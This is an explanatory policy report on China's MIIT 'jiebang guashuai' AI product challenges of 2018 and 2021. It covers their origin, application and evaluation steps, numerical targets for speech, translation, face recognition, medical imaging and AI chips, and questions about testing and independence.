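# China's "Jiebang Guashuai" Challenges for AI Products, 2018–2021

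## What were the challenges, and how did a participant enter and win?

China's *jiebang guashuai* challenges for artificial intelligence (AI) products were open calls by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is responsible for manufacturing, telecommunications and software. MIIT listed products it wanted, set a goal for each, and invited companies, universities and research institutes to commit to reaching it. The first round opened in November 2018 with goals for 2020, and the second opened in 2021 with goals for 2023. To enter, a participant needed a sponsor and had to win one of a few places in its product area. It then had until the deadline to reach the goal, after which MIIT chose the winners based on an evaluation.

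MIIT opened the first round with the *新一代人工智能产业创新重点任务揭榜工作方案* (roughly, "Work Plan for Taking Up the Key Tasks of New Generation AI Industry Innovation", or the 2018 Work Plan). It was public by 14 November 2018, when the technology news site Gizchina (2018) reported on it. The plan lists 17 "directions", most of them product areas such as speech interaction or neural network chips. Each named direction has a task and an "expected target", the level of performance or deployment MIIT wanted by 2020.

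### Where the idea came from

*Jiebang* means taking down a posted notice, and *guashuai* means taking command. The phrase evokes an authority posting a task on a wall; whoever takes down the notice accepts the job and leads it. Its policy use goes back to a speech that Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, gave at a meeting on internet policy on 19 April 2016. In *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, Xi (2016) suggested posting the core technology projects that the country needed and letting anyone with the skill claim one. In the Chinese text, *在网络安全和信息化工作座谈会上的讲话*, he phrased this like a slogan: heroes need no pedigree, and whoever has the ability takes down the notice. Wenhui Bao (2016), a Shanghai newspaper, carried the line four days later.

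Xi made the suggestion briefly, in a passage about alliances between firms. He said only that China "may explore" the method, with both state-owned and private enterprises taking part. His complaints in the same part of the speech explain the method's appeal. He said that China had spent a fair amount on core technology without very clear results so far, and that research ought to end in products on the market instead of reports, papers and laboratory prototypes. In February 2020, while calling for work on vaccines and drugs against Covid-19, Xi reminded the party's Politburo Standing Committee that he had proposed the method in 2016 (Xi, 2020, *习近平论科技创新（2020年）*).

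English readers can easily miss the connection, because translators have rendered the idiom in unrelated ways. The English version of Xi's speech uses "appointing leaders on a list of tasks". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated *jiebang* as "unveiling" in the title of the 2018 document, *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation in the New Generation*, and called the items on the list "challenge tasks".

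The list's content came from two earlier plans. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017; DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the English text. Later that year, MIIT issued an action plan for carrying it out in industry between 2018 and 2020, *促进新一代人工智能产业发展三年行动计划（2018-2020年）*. The action plan covers 17 areas in four groups: smart products, core foundations such as chips and sensors, smart manufacturing, and supporting systems such as training data and test platforms.

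Sixteen of those areas reappear in the 2018 Work Plan, many with the same targets. MIIT replaced the remaining area, new modes of smart manufacturing, with an open category called "other". It may have done so because that area's goals, such as lower operating costs and fewer defective products, concerned the running of factories and would have been hard for a single applicant to submit as a product. More importantly, the Work Plan made particular organisations responsible for targets that the action plan had set for the whole country.

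### The five steps of the first round

**Application.** Any legal entity working on AI technology, products, applications or support services could apply, alone or in a consortium. LexisNexis, a legal information service, says in its summary of the plan that applicants had to be registered in China and have independent legal personality. The application form has boxes for state-owned, private and foreign-funded enterprises, so the Chinese subsidiary of a foreign company could apparently apply too. Applicants had to hold the intellectual property in their product, show a strong capacity for innovation, and promise to finish within the set period.

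The main part of the application was a table of indicators. For each indicator, the applicant entered its current level, its own target for 2020, and a note on what the figure meant or the setting in which it applied. MIIT required applicants to include every indicator in the expected targets, allowed them to add others, and encouraged them to aim above the action plan's figures. In an accompanying task statement of up to 6,000 characters, the applicant compared its product with the international state of the art, set out a timetable, and proposed a test scenario and evaluation method. MIIT kept the indicator tables confidential, for use by its experts and testing bodies. Outsiders can therefore read the national target for a direction, but the published plan does not show what each participant promised or under which test conditions.

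The applicant's legal representative also signed a commitment letter that made the organisation fully legally responsible for the honesty of the application, including its ownership of the intellectual property and the absence of state secrets. On the technical goal, the signatory promised only to make every effort to complete the task and to "strive" for substantive progress in 2020, meeting or exceeding the expected target. The Work Plan contains no penalty for falling short.

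**Recommendation.** Applications could reach MIIT only through a recommending body. This could be the industry department of a province or of a city with provincial-level planning powers, a state-owned group under central government, or an AI industry association. The recommending body checked the applications, ranked its candidates by priority, and forwarded them to MIIT with a reason for each.

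MIIT then convened industry experts and testing bodies for a central review and on-site assessments. They weighed the applicant's existing level, capacity for innovation and potential, the product's indicators, and the regional layout of the industry. MIIT published no weights for these criteria. The regional criterion is unrelated to product performance, and it allowed the ministry to spread places across the country. A December commentary in China Electronics News (2018) presented this as one of the scheme's purposes, with provinces expected to use the challenge to build AI clusters with distinct and complementary strengths.

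MIIT published the names of the participants it admitted, the "selected units", and capped them at five per sub-field. An annex splits the 16 named directions into 33 sub-fields. Service robots have six, from household to surgical robots, while drones have one. The cap therefore allowed 165 places, plus any under "other", but MIIT could exceed it because it applied only "in principle".

Selected units carried out their own projects. MIIT followed their progress, organised interim expert assessments at times it chose, and could adjust the path of a task during the work. It also asked provincial departments and the central state-owned groups to monitor participants closely. The Work Plan sets no fixed schedule for the assessments and has no rule for removing a stalled unit.

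**Evaluation and results.** A unit that had completed its task could apply for evaluation. MIIT again brought in experts, and commissioned qualified third-party bodies with the necessary test facilities, to judge the product against the task and its expected target, taking account of how the industry had developed. MIIT would then choose the "winning units" based on the results, in principle no more than three per sub-field, or 99 across all 33 sub-fields.

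Winning therefore depended partly on rank, and a product could meet every target, place fourth and not receive the title. The allowance for the actual state of the industry arguably also left MIIT free to name a unit whose product had missed a numerical target. Because the evaluation began with the unit's own request, a participant that had fallen short could choose not to request one. Readers of the list of winners could not tell such a participant from one that had narrowly placed fourth.

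### What participants stood to gain

MIIT promised winning units priority "promotion and support" but did not specify what either would involve, and the Work Plan names no central prize sum. MIIT encouraged, but did not require, provinces to give the challenge priority in their matching funds and projects. This local support was meant to help selected units finish the work, so a participant could receive money without winning, and a winner could come from a province that had offered none. CSET describes the application forms as a guide for companies seeking government support, which is accurate if support includes publicity and possible local funds. By contrast, the Ministry of Science and Technology budgeted 870 million yuan of central money for AI research in its *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018).

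The first round began quickly. The commitment letter is pre-printed with the year 2018, which implies that MIIT expected signatures within weeks of the November announcement. On 27 December, the national conference on industry and information technology put the mechanism on its agenda for 2019, China Electronics News reported. Because the targets were set for 2020, selected units had at most two years to meet them.

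### The second round

MIIT opened the next round with an application guide, *2021年人工智能产业创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2021), or the 2021 Guide. The letter that applicants signed refers to an accompanying notice from the ministry's General Office on organising that year's challenge. In 2018 MIIT had put the tasks, targets, procedure and forms into one plan. The 2021 Guide contains the tasks, targets and forms, but not the five steps or the caps on the number of selected and winning units.

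| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Opening document | 2018 Work Plan | 2021 Guide |
| Official name of the exercise | *Jiebang* for key tasks of new generation AI industry innovation | *Jiebang guashuai* for AI industry innovation tasks |
| Directions | 16 named, plus "other" | 17 named, plus "other" |
| Sub-fields in the named directions | 33 | None |
| Year of the targets | 2020 | 2023 |
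| Caps in the opening document | Five selected and three winning units per sub-field | None |

The 2021 application process was much like that of 2018. The same kinds of recommending bodies ranked their candidates. Applicants entered current levels and their own targets in a confidential table, wrote a task statement of up to 6,000 characters, and signed a nearly identical letter, with 2023 in place of 2020. But in 2021 they entered for a whole direction rather than a narrower category within one, and MIIT replaced the long 2018 catalogue of reference indicators with a single worked example, for cloud AI chips. This gave participants more say in which figures, beyond the printed targets, would describe their product. The targets also had a different basis, because the three-year action plan behind the first list had run out in 2020.

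The two rounds belong to the same programme, although their official titles differ. The 2018 title has only *jiebang*, "taking down the notice". The 2021 title uses the full four-character phrase and omits "new generation" and "key". MIIT had already adopted the full phrase for the first round by the end of 2018. The December conference that year referred to a *jiebang guashuai* mechanism for the key tasks of AI industry innovation.

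The scheme has continued since. MIIT's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (5 November 2025) invited entries for a later round. MIIT publishes the selected units, they have up to two years from that date to finish, a third-party body tests the results, and MIIT names the winners. This sequence is the same as in 2018, but the notice doesn't establish which caps or criteria applied in 2021. It also limits how many projects each body can recommend, generally to 50 for a province and five for a central state-owned group. Six provinces and municipalities that had offered their own support measures, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, could recommend 20 more.

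## What did a product have to achieve?

In the first round, MIIT included at least one figure in the expected targets for nine of its 16 named directions: drones, medical imaging, face recognition, speech, translation, sensors, neural network chips, manufacturing equipment and network infrastructure. It described the targets only in words for connected vehicles, service robots, smart home products, open-source platforms, training data, testing and patent services, and cybersecurity. In the second round, it gave figures for 15 of the 17 named directions, all except guidance devices for blind people and industrial inspection by camera.

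Some of the targets without figures were still fairly easy to check. A connected vehicle had to reach conditional automation, in which it drives itself in certain conditions while a person stays ready to take over. Home robots had to be in mass production, while firefighting and rehabilitation robots needed only a working prototype and a demonstration. The target for smart home products was much harder to check because it required only that their "level of intelligence" rise markedly.

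The phrase that CSET translates as "international advanced level" is also vague. MIIT required face recognition, speech and translation products to reach this level as well as meet their numerical targets. It didn't name any foreign products or a date for the comparison, so an evaluator had to decide which rivals counted and whether to use those of 2018 or 2020.

Most of the 2018 figures came from the three-year action plan, but MIIT left out some of the plan's figures. It dropped the goal of smart televisions making up 90% of the television market, which no single applicant could have achieved. It also dropped a minimum speed for 3D printing equipment, although a single applicant could have met that target.

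### The two sets of figures

MIIT had opened the second round by late October 2021, and applicants in Chongqing had until 15 November to register. The table compares the second round's main figures with those of 2018.

| Product | 2018 target, for 2020 | 2021 target, for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese speech recognition, average over several settings | 96% | 98% |
| Far-field speech recognition | Over 92% at 5 metres | Over 95%, no distance given |
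| Recognising what a user wants | Over 90% | At least 95% |
| Translation | Over 85% accuracy, Chinese–English in both directions | Over 90% for faithfulness and over 90% for fluency, in a multilingual system |
| Face recognition | Over 97% of faces detected and over 90% correctly recognised, in complex moving scenes | New targets for 3D systems |
| Medical imaging | Over 95% detection, under 1% false negatives, under 5% false positives | No named direction |
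| Chip for data centres | 128 TFLOPS at 16 bits, over 1 TFLOPS per watt | 128 TFLOPS at 16 bits, within 400 W for training or 75 W for inference |
| Chip for end devices | Over 1 TOPS per watt, on a 16-bit basis | Over 5 TOPS per watt at 8 bits, within 2 W |
| Acoustic sensor | 70 dB signal-to-noise ratio, 135 dB overload point | The same |
| Drone | Camera mount steady to 0.005°, obstacle sensing in all directions | Obstacle sensing in all directions, at least 14 m/s while avoiding obstacles |
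| Factory inspection by camera | 90% recognition accuracy | "Meets actual production needs" |

The acoustic sensor is the clearest example of a target that did not change, with the same signal-to-noise ratio and overload point in both rounds. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the sound the sensor picks up with the noise the sensor itself produces, and the overload point is the loudest sound it can take before the signal distorts. The 2018 target also required mass production, which the 2021 target does not mention. Chinese firms may have missed the goal in 2020, or MIIT may simply have reused the wording.

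### Speech, translation and faces

Raising the speech recognition target from 96% to 98% halves the permitted errors, from four in 100 to two. The target for recognising a user's intention also halves them, from 10 in 100 to five. For far-field recognition, the permitted errors fall from eight in 100 to five, but the targets are harder to compare because only the 2018 one specifies a distance, 5 metres. Echo and background noise make speech harder to recognise as the speaker moves away, so 95% at 2 metres could be easier to achieve than 92% at 5.

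MIIT also did not state what units the percentages were based on. If a system gets 96% of Chinese characters right and its errors fall at random, it will get a whole 20-character sentence right only about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44). At 98%, the share rises to about 67%. A company that counted sentences would need a far better product to reach 96% than one that counted characters. Slator, a language-industry news site, noted that the action plan did not explain how the speech and translation percentages would be assessed or calculated.

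The test setting matters just as much. According to Synced's *Will iFlytek Voice Input's 98% Accuracy Kill the Keyboard?* (2017), voice typing from iFlytek, China's best-known speech technology company, had reached 97% accuracy by 2014 and 98% by November 2017. On those figures, iFlytek had passed MIIT's 2020 target before MIIT set it and had already equalled its 2023 target. But people usually dictate to a phone from close by, while MIIT wanted an average over several settings it didn't name. The target could have been trivial or difficult, depending on which settings an evaluator chose.

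In 2021 MIIT added requirements closer to what a user would notice. A voice assistant could wake by mistake no more than once in 24 hours, had to respond in under two seconds on average, and had to handle at least five foreign languages, minority languages or dialects. Its synthetic speech needed a mean opinion score, usually the average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5, of at least 4.2. For translation, MIIT replaced the single "accuracy" score of 2018 with separate scores for faithfulness to the original and fluency. This is an improvement, since a translation can read well and still be wrong, but MIIT again did not specify who would score the translations or which texts would be used.

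The 2018 face recognition target had a similar gap. If the 90% for correct recognition applied only to faces the system had detected, the system needed to identify about 87% of all faces in a scene (0.97 × 0.90). If it applied to every face, the system needed to identify 90%. MIIT also set no size for the database, although picking one person out of a thousand is much easier than picking one out of ten million.

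### How demanding were the chip targets?

Chip makers measure speed in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) or, for integers, usually in TOPS (trillions of operations per second). A floating-point number uses some bits for its digits and others for its scale, as in scientific notation, so it can cover a very wide range of values. Dividing either speed by the chip's power draw in watts gives its efficiency. A label such as FP16 (16-bit floating point) or INT8 (8-bit integer) identifies the number format.

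The format matters because the same hardware can do more operations on shorter numbers. According to TechInsights, a semiconductor analysis company, Huawei's Ascend 910 data-centre chip has 32 cores with 4,096 arithmetic units each. In one clock cycle, a unit can do either one multiply-and-add step on 16-bit numbers or two on 8-bit numbers. The chip's peak is therefore 256 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 512 TOPS at 8 bits.

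An 8-bit figure is also a weaker guide to a chip's possible uses. *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2020) explains that developers generally use floating-point numbers for training, when a model learns from data. Integers often suffice for inference, when the finished model processes new inputs. The *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) still marks the precision of every peak figure it plots.

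MIIT's 2018 target for a training chip was 128 TFLOPS at 16 bits and more than 1 TFLOPS per watt, so a chip with exactly 128 TFLOPS had to draw less than 128 watts. This was hard to achieve. Among the products that Reuther and colleagues had surveyed by June 2020, almost all that drew less than 100 watts could do only inference.

China also started from a weak position in AI chips. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) found that the major Chinese technology firms ran their AI applications on foreign chips, and that China had no serious competitor in graphics processors, the chips most used to train AI. They thought China had better prospects in small chips for phones and other devices.

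Eighteen months later, Huawei launched the Ascend 910. Huawei (2019) gave its maximum power as 310 watts, which works out to 0.83 TFLOPS per watt at 16 bits (256 ÷ 310). The chip had twice the speed MIIT wanted, more than a year before the deadline, but on these figures it missed the efficiency target. Its 8-bit efficiency was 1.65 TOPS per watt, so the chip would have passed if someone had compared that figure with the 16-bit target.

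In 2021 MIIT set separate limits for training and inference chips. A training chip again needed 128 TFLOPS at 16 bits but could now draw up to 400 watts, so 0.32 TFLOPS per watt was enough, less than a third of the 2018 minimum. An inference chip needed the same speed within 75 watts, or about 1.7 TFLOPS per watt, which was stricter than the 2018 minimum.

The new target called for chips to reach, by 2023, about 41% of the FP16 speed of the A100, a leading training chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2020. Nvidia lists 312 TFLOPS at FP16 for the version with a 400-watt limit. The comparison is rough, because MIIT specified typical power and Nvidia lists the maximum. At FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format, MIIT asked for 32 TFLOPS, more than the A100's 19.5.

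The 2021 TF32 target for inference chips may be a mistake. Nvidia introduced the TF32 format with the A100, which runs it at half the speed of FP16. MIIT's training target has the same ratio, with 64 TFLOPS at TF32 and 128 at FP16. But the inference target is 128 TFLOPS for both, which would require twice the training chip's TF32 speed at less than a fifth of the power.

For chips in end devices, the minimum rose from 1 TOPS per watt in 2018 to 5 in 2021, but MIIT also switched the measure from 16-bit to 8-bit operations. On hardware that runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, as the Ascend 910 does, the real increase would be about two and a half times. MIIT also added a class of "edge" chips, which process data near where it arises, for example in a roadside box. These had to deliver at least 20 TOPS at 8 bits, use no more than 16 watts and exceed 2 TOPS per watt. A chip that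 delivered exactly 20 TOPS therefore had to use less than 10 watts, and one that used the full 16 watts had to deliver more than 32 TOPS.

Fixed performance targets for chips become outdated quickly. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* lists up to 486 TFLOPS at 16-bit half precision (FP16) for Huawei's Ascend 950PR, almost four times the target in both rounds. For its 2025 round, MIIT switched to a relative target of at least 90% of the half-precision performance of advanced foreign training chips.

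### A medical target with two meanings

For medical imaging, MIIT wanted a detection rate above 95% for typical diseases of the brain, lungs, eyes, bones, breasts, and cardiovascular system. The false-negative rate had to be below 1% and the false-positive rate below 5%. A false negative is a scan showing disease that the system passes as healthy, and a false positive is a healthy scan that it flags as diseased. MIIT did not specify what each rate was a percentage of.

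If 100 of 1,000 scans show disease, and the detection rate is the share of those 100 that the system finds, it must find at least 96 to meet the 95% target and can miss four. In medical statistics, the false-negative rate is normally the share of the same 100 scans that the system misses. Missing four would then give a rate of 4%, well over the 1% limit, and the system could not miss any. On this definition the 95% target is redundant, because any system that meets the 1% limit finds more than 99% of the diseased scans.

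The two figures are consistent if the 1% refers to all 1,000 scans. Four missed cases are then 0.4%, and the system could miss up to nine and stay within the limit. MIIT may have had this in mind, since it would otherwise have had little reason to print both figures. But a rate based on all scans depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were ill, a system could miss nine of them and still have a false-negative rate below 1%, so only the detection target would give patients real protection.

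The false-positive limit is equally ambiguous. If it means the share of the 900 healthy scans that are wrongly flagged, it permits 44 false alarms. If it means the share of flagged scans that are healthy, a system that correctly finds 96 cases can add only five false alarms, because five out of 101 is just under 5%. A radiologist who has to check every flagged scan would therefore review up to 140 scans under the first reading and 101 under the second.

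MIIT also did not say whether a product had to reach the figures for every disease or on average. In the English version of the action plan (Triolo and Kania, 2018, *Translation*), the figures were for "the most advanced" system in China. MIIT left out that qualifier in the 2018 Work Plan, which turned a goal for the country's best system into one for every participant in the direction. Medical imaging was no longer a named direction in 2021, so the second round did not clarify the definitions.

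### What the 2021 list added

The addition that looks most significant today is large pretrained models, which learn from a broad body of data before developers adapt them to particular tasks. MIIT wanted a model that covered text in several languages, speech, images and video, with parameters "at least" at the hundred-billion scale. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, 100 billion of them take up 200 gigabytes, so holding the model in memory would need three A100 chips of the larger, 80-gigabyte version. MIIT set no score for how well the model had to translate, answer questions or recognise an image, so a large but poorly trained model could have met the numerical part of the target. The rest of the target covered tools for developers and large-scale use in industries such as medicine and finance.

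MIIT also asked for platforms to test the security of AI systems. In 2018 its cybersecurity direction had covered smart products and the use of AI in security software. The new platforms were to test the models themselves, including those for face recognition and automated driving. One option was a platform with at least 10 digital and two physical "black-box" adversarial attacks. In an adversarial attack, the tester slightly alters an input to make the model misjudge it, and "black-box" means that the tester cannot see the model's inner workings. A physical attack might use a sticker on a road sign. MIIT again specified the number of methods but not how many weaknesses they had to find.

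The new 3D face recognition target is far more specific than its 2018 predecessor. The camera had to be accurate to 1 millimetre at a distance of 1 metre. The system had to reject at least 99.9% of photographs, screen images, masks and model heads while accepting at least 99% of live faces. MIIT required fewer than one false match in 10 million and capped wrongful rejections at 5%. Its task description mentions a database of 10 million faces. If the false-match limit applies to each comparison, a system at that limit would produce about one false match per search of the database.

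A security platform, a robot or a training data library needed only "one or more" of the listed capabilities, and participants could choose which. One data library could qualify with 90,000 hours of speech and another with 15 million images, as long as over 97% of the labels were correct in each. This let specialised firms take part, but two products on the same list of winners could have met different requirements.

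### The figures that stayed in the application form

Participants had to fill some of these gaps themselves in the confidential indicator table. For example, a speech company could state that its 96% figure was based on characters and that it had tested in a moving car. MIIT asked participants to set goals no lower than the minimum they expected to achieve, but did not explicitly rule out goals below the national target.

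The 2018 form also contained measures that the public targets lacked. For automated-driving software, MIIT suggested the number of human interventions per kilometre and the distance driven on roads. For medical systems, it suggested the number of clinical images already collected, and for chips, whether the company owned the instruction set (the basic commands a processor can execute). Most product areas had an entry for commercial use, such as market share or economic benefit. MIIT attached no minimum values to these suggestions, so in a direction such as connected vehicles, the only performance figures were those participants wrote down.

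A customer or foreign analyst therefore could not tell whether two companies that had both promised MIIT 98% meant the same test. Outsiders also could not work out how much a participant had improved, because its starting level was in the same table.

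## Who tested the products, and who was selected?

A search did not find MIIT's official lists of selected or winning units for either round, so there is no reliable count by product area, region or type of organisation. No winners were identified, and the only participant identified was the carmaker Chery, which says that MIIT selected it in the first round.

The lists may still exist. Chery writes that the ministry's General Office released one. In 2025 MIIT also barred projects that had won earlier calls from applying again, which would be hard to enforce without a record of the winners. Listed companies may have mentioned their selection in stock exchange filings or prospectuses.

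### Applicant, selected unit or winner?

A company that calls itself a *jiebang danwei* (揭榜单位), a "unit that takes down the notice", may have applied without being selected. In the 2018 Work Plan, the term means a selected unit, but MIIT also printed it on the application form as the label for the box where each applicant entered its name. The plan's term for a winning unit is *gongguan chenggong danwei* (攻关成功单位), a unit that has succeeded in solving the problem.

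In a later call for AI medical devices, MIIT referred to the winners as *jiebang yousheng danwei* (揭榜优胜单位). This term differs by only two characters from the 2018 term for a selected unit.

MIIT let applicants enter several product areas, with a separate task statement for each, so the same company could win in one and fail in another.

### The one known participant

Chery's product was a communication system for cars with driver assistance or automated driving. It fits the sub-field of on-board communication systems, one of three that MIIT listed under connected vehicles. The main technology in this sub-field is V2X ("vehicle to everything"), which lets a car exchange data with other cars, roadside equipment and the network.

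MIIT's goal for 2020 was for V2X systems to reach the "international advanced level" in communication capability and energy efficiency, and to meet the needs of conditional automation. Its suggested metrics included communication chip performance, the number of V2X applications supported, compliance with standards, and security.

Chery's announcement contains none of these measurements, so the record of its product ends at selection. The announcement is mostly about the company's partners and plans. Chery set up an automated driving platform with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2010, and later worked with the technology company Baidu and with China Telecom. It expected to achieve conditional automation, the level MIIT wanted, by 2020 and highly automated driving by 2025. But Chery entered the communication system, so even a win would not have shown that its cars could drive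 themselves.

The announcement is undated and gives December 2019 as the start of recruitment, more than a year after MIIT published the Work Plan. That date is probably an error for December 2018. Chery mentions road tests it began in North America in 2019, so the list dates from that year or later. If it came out in late 2019 or early 2020, selected units had about a year or less before the deadline, rather than the two years the Work Plan's dates suggest.

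Chery presented its selection as "recognition of Chery's AI achievements". That is partly fair, because MIIT judged applicants partly on their record. They had to document their revenue and research spending, and supply proof of patents, awards and official titles such as "high-tech enterprise". They also had to show how well the product currently performed and how widely customers used it, for example with third-party test reports. MIIT made its selection before the products had to meet the 2020 target.

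News coverage could make the first call sound like more than an invitation to apply. When MIIT had only just invited applications, the South China Morning Post described the call as recruitment for a "so-called national team" and quoted the aim of "selecting the best from the best".

### Why famous names don't fill the gap

The missing names include every selected and winning unit in speech, computer vision, medical imaging and chips. In its December 2018 commentary on the scheme, China Electronics News mentions the chip designers Cambricon and Horizon Robotics, along with Huawei, as examples of Chinese companies making faster breakthroughs. This describes the industry in general and does not show that these companies took part.

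Likewise, the published figures for iFlytek's speech recognition and Huawei's Ascend 910 chip help show how hard the targets were, but they don't show that either company applied.

A capable company could easily have missed out because there were so few places. China Electronics News cites an estimate by the research institute CCID that China had more than 2,000 AI companies. The cap allowed 165 places in the named directions, so MIIT could have selected at most about one company in 12, even if every place had gone to a different company and none to a university.

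### Who did the testing?

MIIT did not name its third-party testers in the 2018 Work Plan. The 2021 Guide names no testing body, test set or test conditions.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), two research and testing institutes under MIIT, are obvious candidates for having tested the products. For the 2025 round, MIIT had applicants register and submit their forms through a CAICT website, so CAICT at least helped run the application process. This does not establish that CAICT tested products in 2018 or 2021, and there is even less evidence that CESI did.

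CAICT also publicises the industry's work. CSET's *China's Use of AI in its COVID-19 Response* summarises a March 2020 CAICT report on digital health technology against the epidemic. According to CSET, CAICT compiled the report from news reports, company press releases and academic journals. This is a legitimate way to showcase products, but it doesn't test them. An institute that both promotes an industry and evaluates its products may be inclined to judge them generously. It is unknown whether this happened in the challenges.

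China was also still building the means to test AI products. One of the 16 directions MIIT named in 2018 covered standards, testing and patent services, and MIIT wanted a third-party pilot test platform operating by 2020, the same year the other products were due for evaluation. Under another direction, MIIT asked for standard test datasets as well as training data, but it set an expected target only for the amount of training and industry data.

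The Work Plan has no rule against testing organisations entering the challenge, so in principle an institute could have competed in the testing direction while evaluating products in another.

MIIT continued to commission test tools in the second round. Under one direction, it called for a platform to test automated driving in simulation, with at least 1,000 scenes and simulated cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Simulation lets a tester repeat a dangerous situation exactly and without risk, but the results are useful only if the simulated sensors and vehicles behave like real ones. MIIT asked for "high confidence" in the simulation but set no figure for how closely it had to match tests on the road.

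### How large did the tests need to be?

A product can pass a short test by luck. Suppose a speech system's true accuracy is 95%, just below the 2018 target of 96%, and its errors are independent. In a test of 200 items, it has about a one-in-three chance of scoring at least 96%. With 1,000 items the chance falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 it is close to zero. MIIT did not publish a minimum number of items, so a score of 96% could have been strong or weak evidence of a product's true accuracy.

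Measuring rare errors requires much larger tests. The table shows the smallest test that could support some of MIIT's targets if the product made no errors. In a test of that size, a product whose true error rate is exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of making no errors.

| Target | Smallest error-free test |
|---|---|
| Medical imaging: under 1% false negatives | 299 scans showing disease |
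| 3D face recognition: at least 99.9% of photographs, masks and similar fakes rejected | 2,995 attempts with fakes |
| 3D face recognition: fewer than one false match in 10 million | About 30 million comparisons between different people |
| Voice assistant: no more than one false wake-up in 24 hours | 72 hours |

The medical figure depends on defining the false-negative rate as the share of diseased scans that the system misses. MIIT listed six disease areas, so testing each separately would take about 1,800 diseased scans in total, and more if the system missed any. Specialists would also have to establish the correct diagnosis for every scan.

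The face recognition test is easier to set up than it looks, because comparing about 7,750 people with one another produces 30 million pairs. However, each person appears in thousands of pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and a careful tester would want more people.

One day of testing would be far too short for the voice assistant. A device that wakes by mistake twice a day on average has about a 40% chance of waking by mistake at most once on a given day.

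The size of these tests is a good argument for running them centrally. A hospital choosing an imaging system could rarely assemble 1,800 suitable scans with confirmed diagnoses, and a small company would struggle to test its face recognition on thousands of people. A well-equipped institute could build such a test set once, use it for every participant, and keep the data secret so that companies couldn't train their systems on it.

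### What did a win certify?

A win in the first round meant, at most, that experts had judged a product successful after a third-party evaluation and placed it among the best in its sub-field. This is stronger evidence than a company's own claim about its accuracy. The evaluation also covered products that are hard to score with one number, such as a firefighting robot, where an expert can watch a demonstration and ask how the system copes when something goes wrong.

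The comparison covered only products whose makers had entered, won a place and later asked for evaluation, so a company that never applied could have been selling a better product. MIIT did not link the title to approval for use in hospitals or on public roads.

Participants proposed their own test settings and methods, and the Work Plan does not specify whether evaluators had to replace these with a common test. Without a common test, one speech system might have been tested in a quiet office and another in a moving car, and their scores would have been a poor basis for choosing the winners.

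Letting evaluators weigh the actual state of the industry as well as the targets made sense because MIIT had set the targets two years ahead in a fast-moving field. Under a strict pass mark, a chip like the Ascend 910 would have failed on efficiency alone. Evaluators could also have asked for more than the target where companies had already passed it, as iFlytek apparently had in dictation. Without published reasons for the decisions, outsiders can't tell whether this flexibility made winning easier or harder.

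A more serious concern is that MIIT set the targets, chose the participants, commissioned the testers and named the winners. It had also told the industry that the scheme would produce "iconic" products, in CSET's translation, and set "benchmarks" for others. "Benchmark" here translates *biaogan* (标杆), a model to follow, not a standard test. A round with few winners would have reflected badly on the ministry's own programme. Third-party testers could protect against favouritism towards a particular company, but if they were institutes under MIIT, they were less independent of the ministry's wish for the round to succeed.

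The Ministry of Science and Technology gave future users a larger part in testing the products. In 2021 it posted its own *jiebang guashuai* list of eight tasks in areas such as the justice system, financial supervision and education. Teams agreed on milestones, and the ministry released money in stages and could stop a project that was going badly. For final acceptance, users as well as third parties assessed the products in real working conditions.

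User testing suited those tasks because each had a clear end user, such as a court. A speech system or a chip has many possible customers with different needs, so a laboratory test may be a fairer way to compare competing products. But a laboratory test may miss problems that appear only in daily use, and MIIT could have required both kinds of test.

The missing lists would identify the winners but might not show how well their products performed. MIIT's list of winners from the later medical device call gives the project number, project name and lead organisation, but no score. If the earlier lists used the same format, they would also omit the other members of a winning consortium, so a count by region or type of organisation would cover only the lead organisations.

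## What did the challenges do for industrial policy?

The challenges let MIIT steer AI development without paying for most of it, because participants found the money, staff and equipment. MIIT mainly contributed information. Its list showed companies and local officials where the ministry expected the industry to go, and its choice of participants showed banks, investors and customers which ones its experts rated highly.

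That information can be valuable because AI products are hard for outsiders to judge. A bank may not be able to tell whether a start-up's chip design is good, but the start-up's selection as one of five units gives the bank a reason to look more closely.

It is less clear whether the scheme changed what companies did. A company already building a speech system for sale could enter that system, carry on as before and receive a title. There was no central prize or penalty, so MIIT could change such a company's plans only if the company thought the title, or the local support that came with it, was worth extra effort.

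### What local governments added

No known local reward for selected or winning units in MIIT's AI rounds has a stated amount, so the cash value of selection is unknown. In its 2025 notice, MIIT asked provinces to help both selected and winning units with funding, places to try out their products, and promotion, but it didn't specify any amounts.

MIIT gave provinces an incentive to help by letting those that offered support measures recommend more projects. The ministry could thus encourage local spending without adding its own money.

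Some cities run their own versions of the challenge. Under draft rules from Shenzhen's industry and information technology bureau, the city would first approve an AI project, then pay in instalments, and could recover money. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (2025) opened a call for general-purpose AI in five areas, including AI for science and embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot or other physical body). These programmes are separate from MIIT's challenge, so their grants are not rewards for winning it.

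### The science ministry's alternative

In 2018 MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology both wanted AI chips, but at different stages of development. MIIT asked for a product that met speed and efficiency targets. The Ministry of Science and Technology asked for an instruction set, common standards and a chip to verify them, so that software would not depend on one company's hardware.

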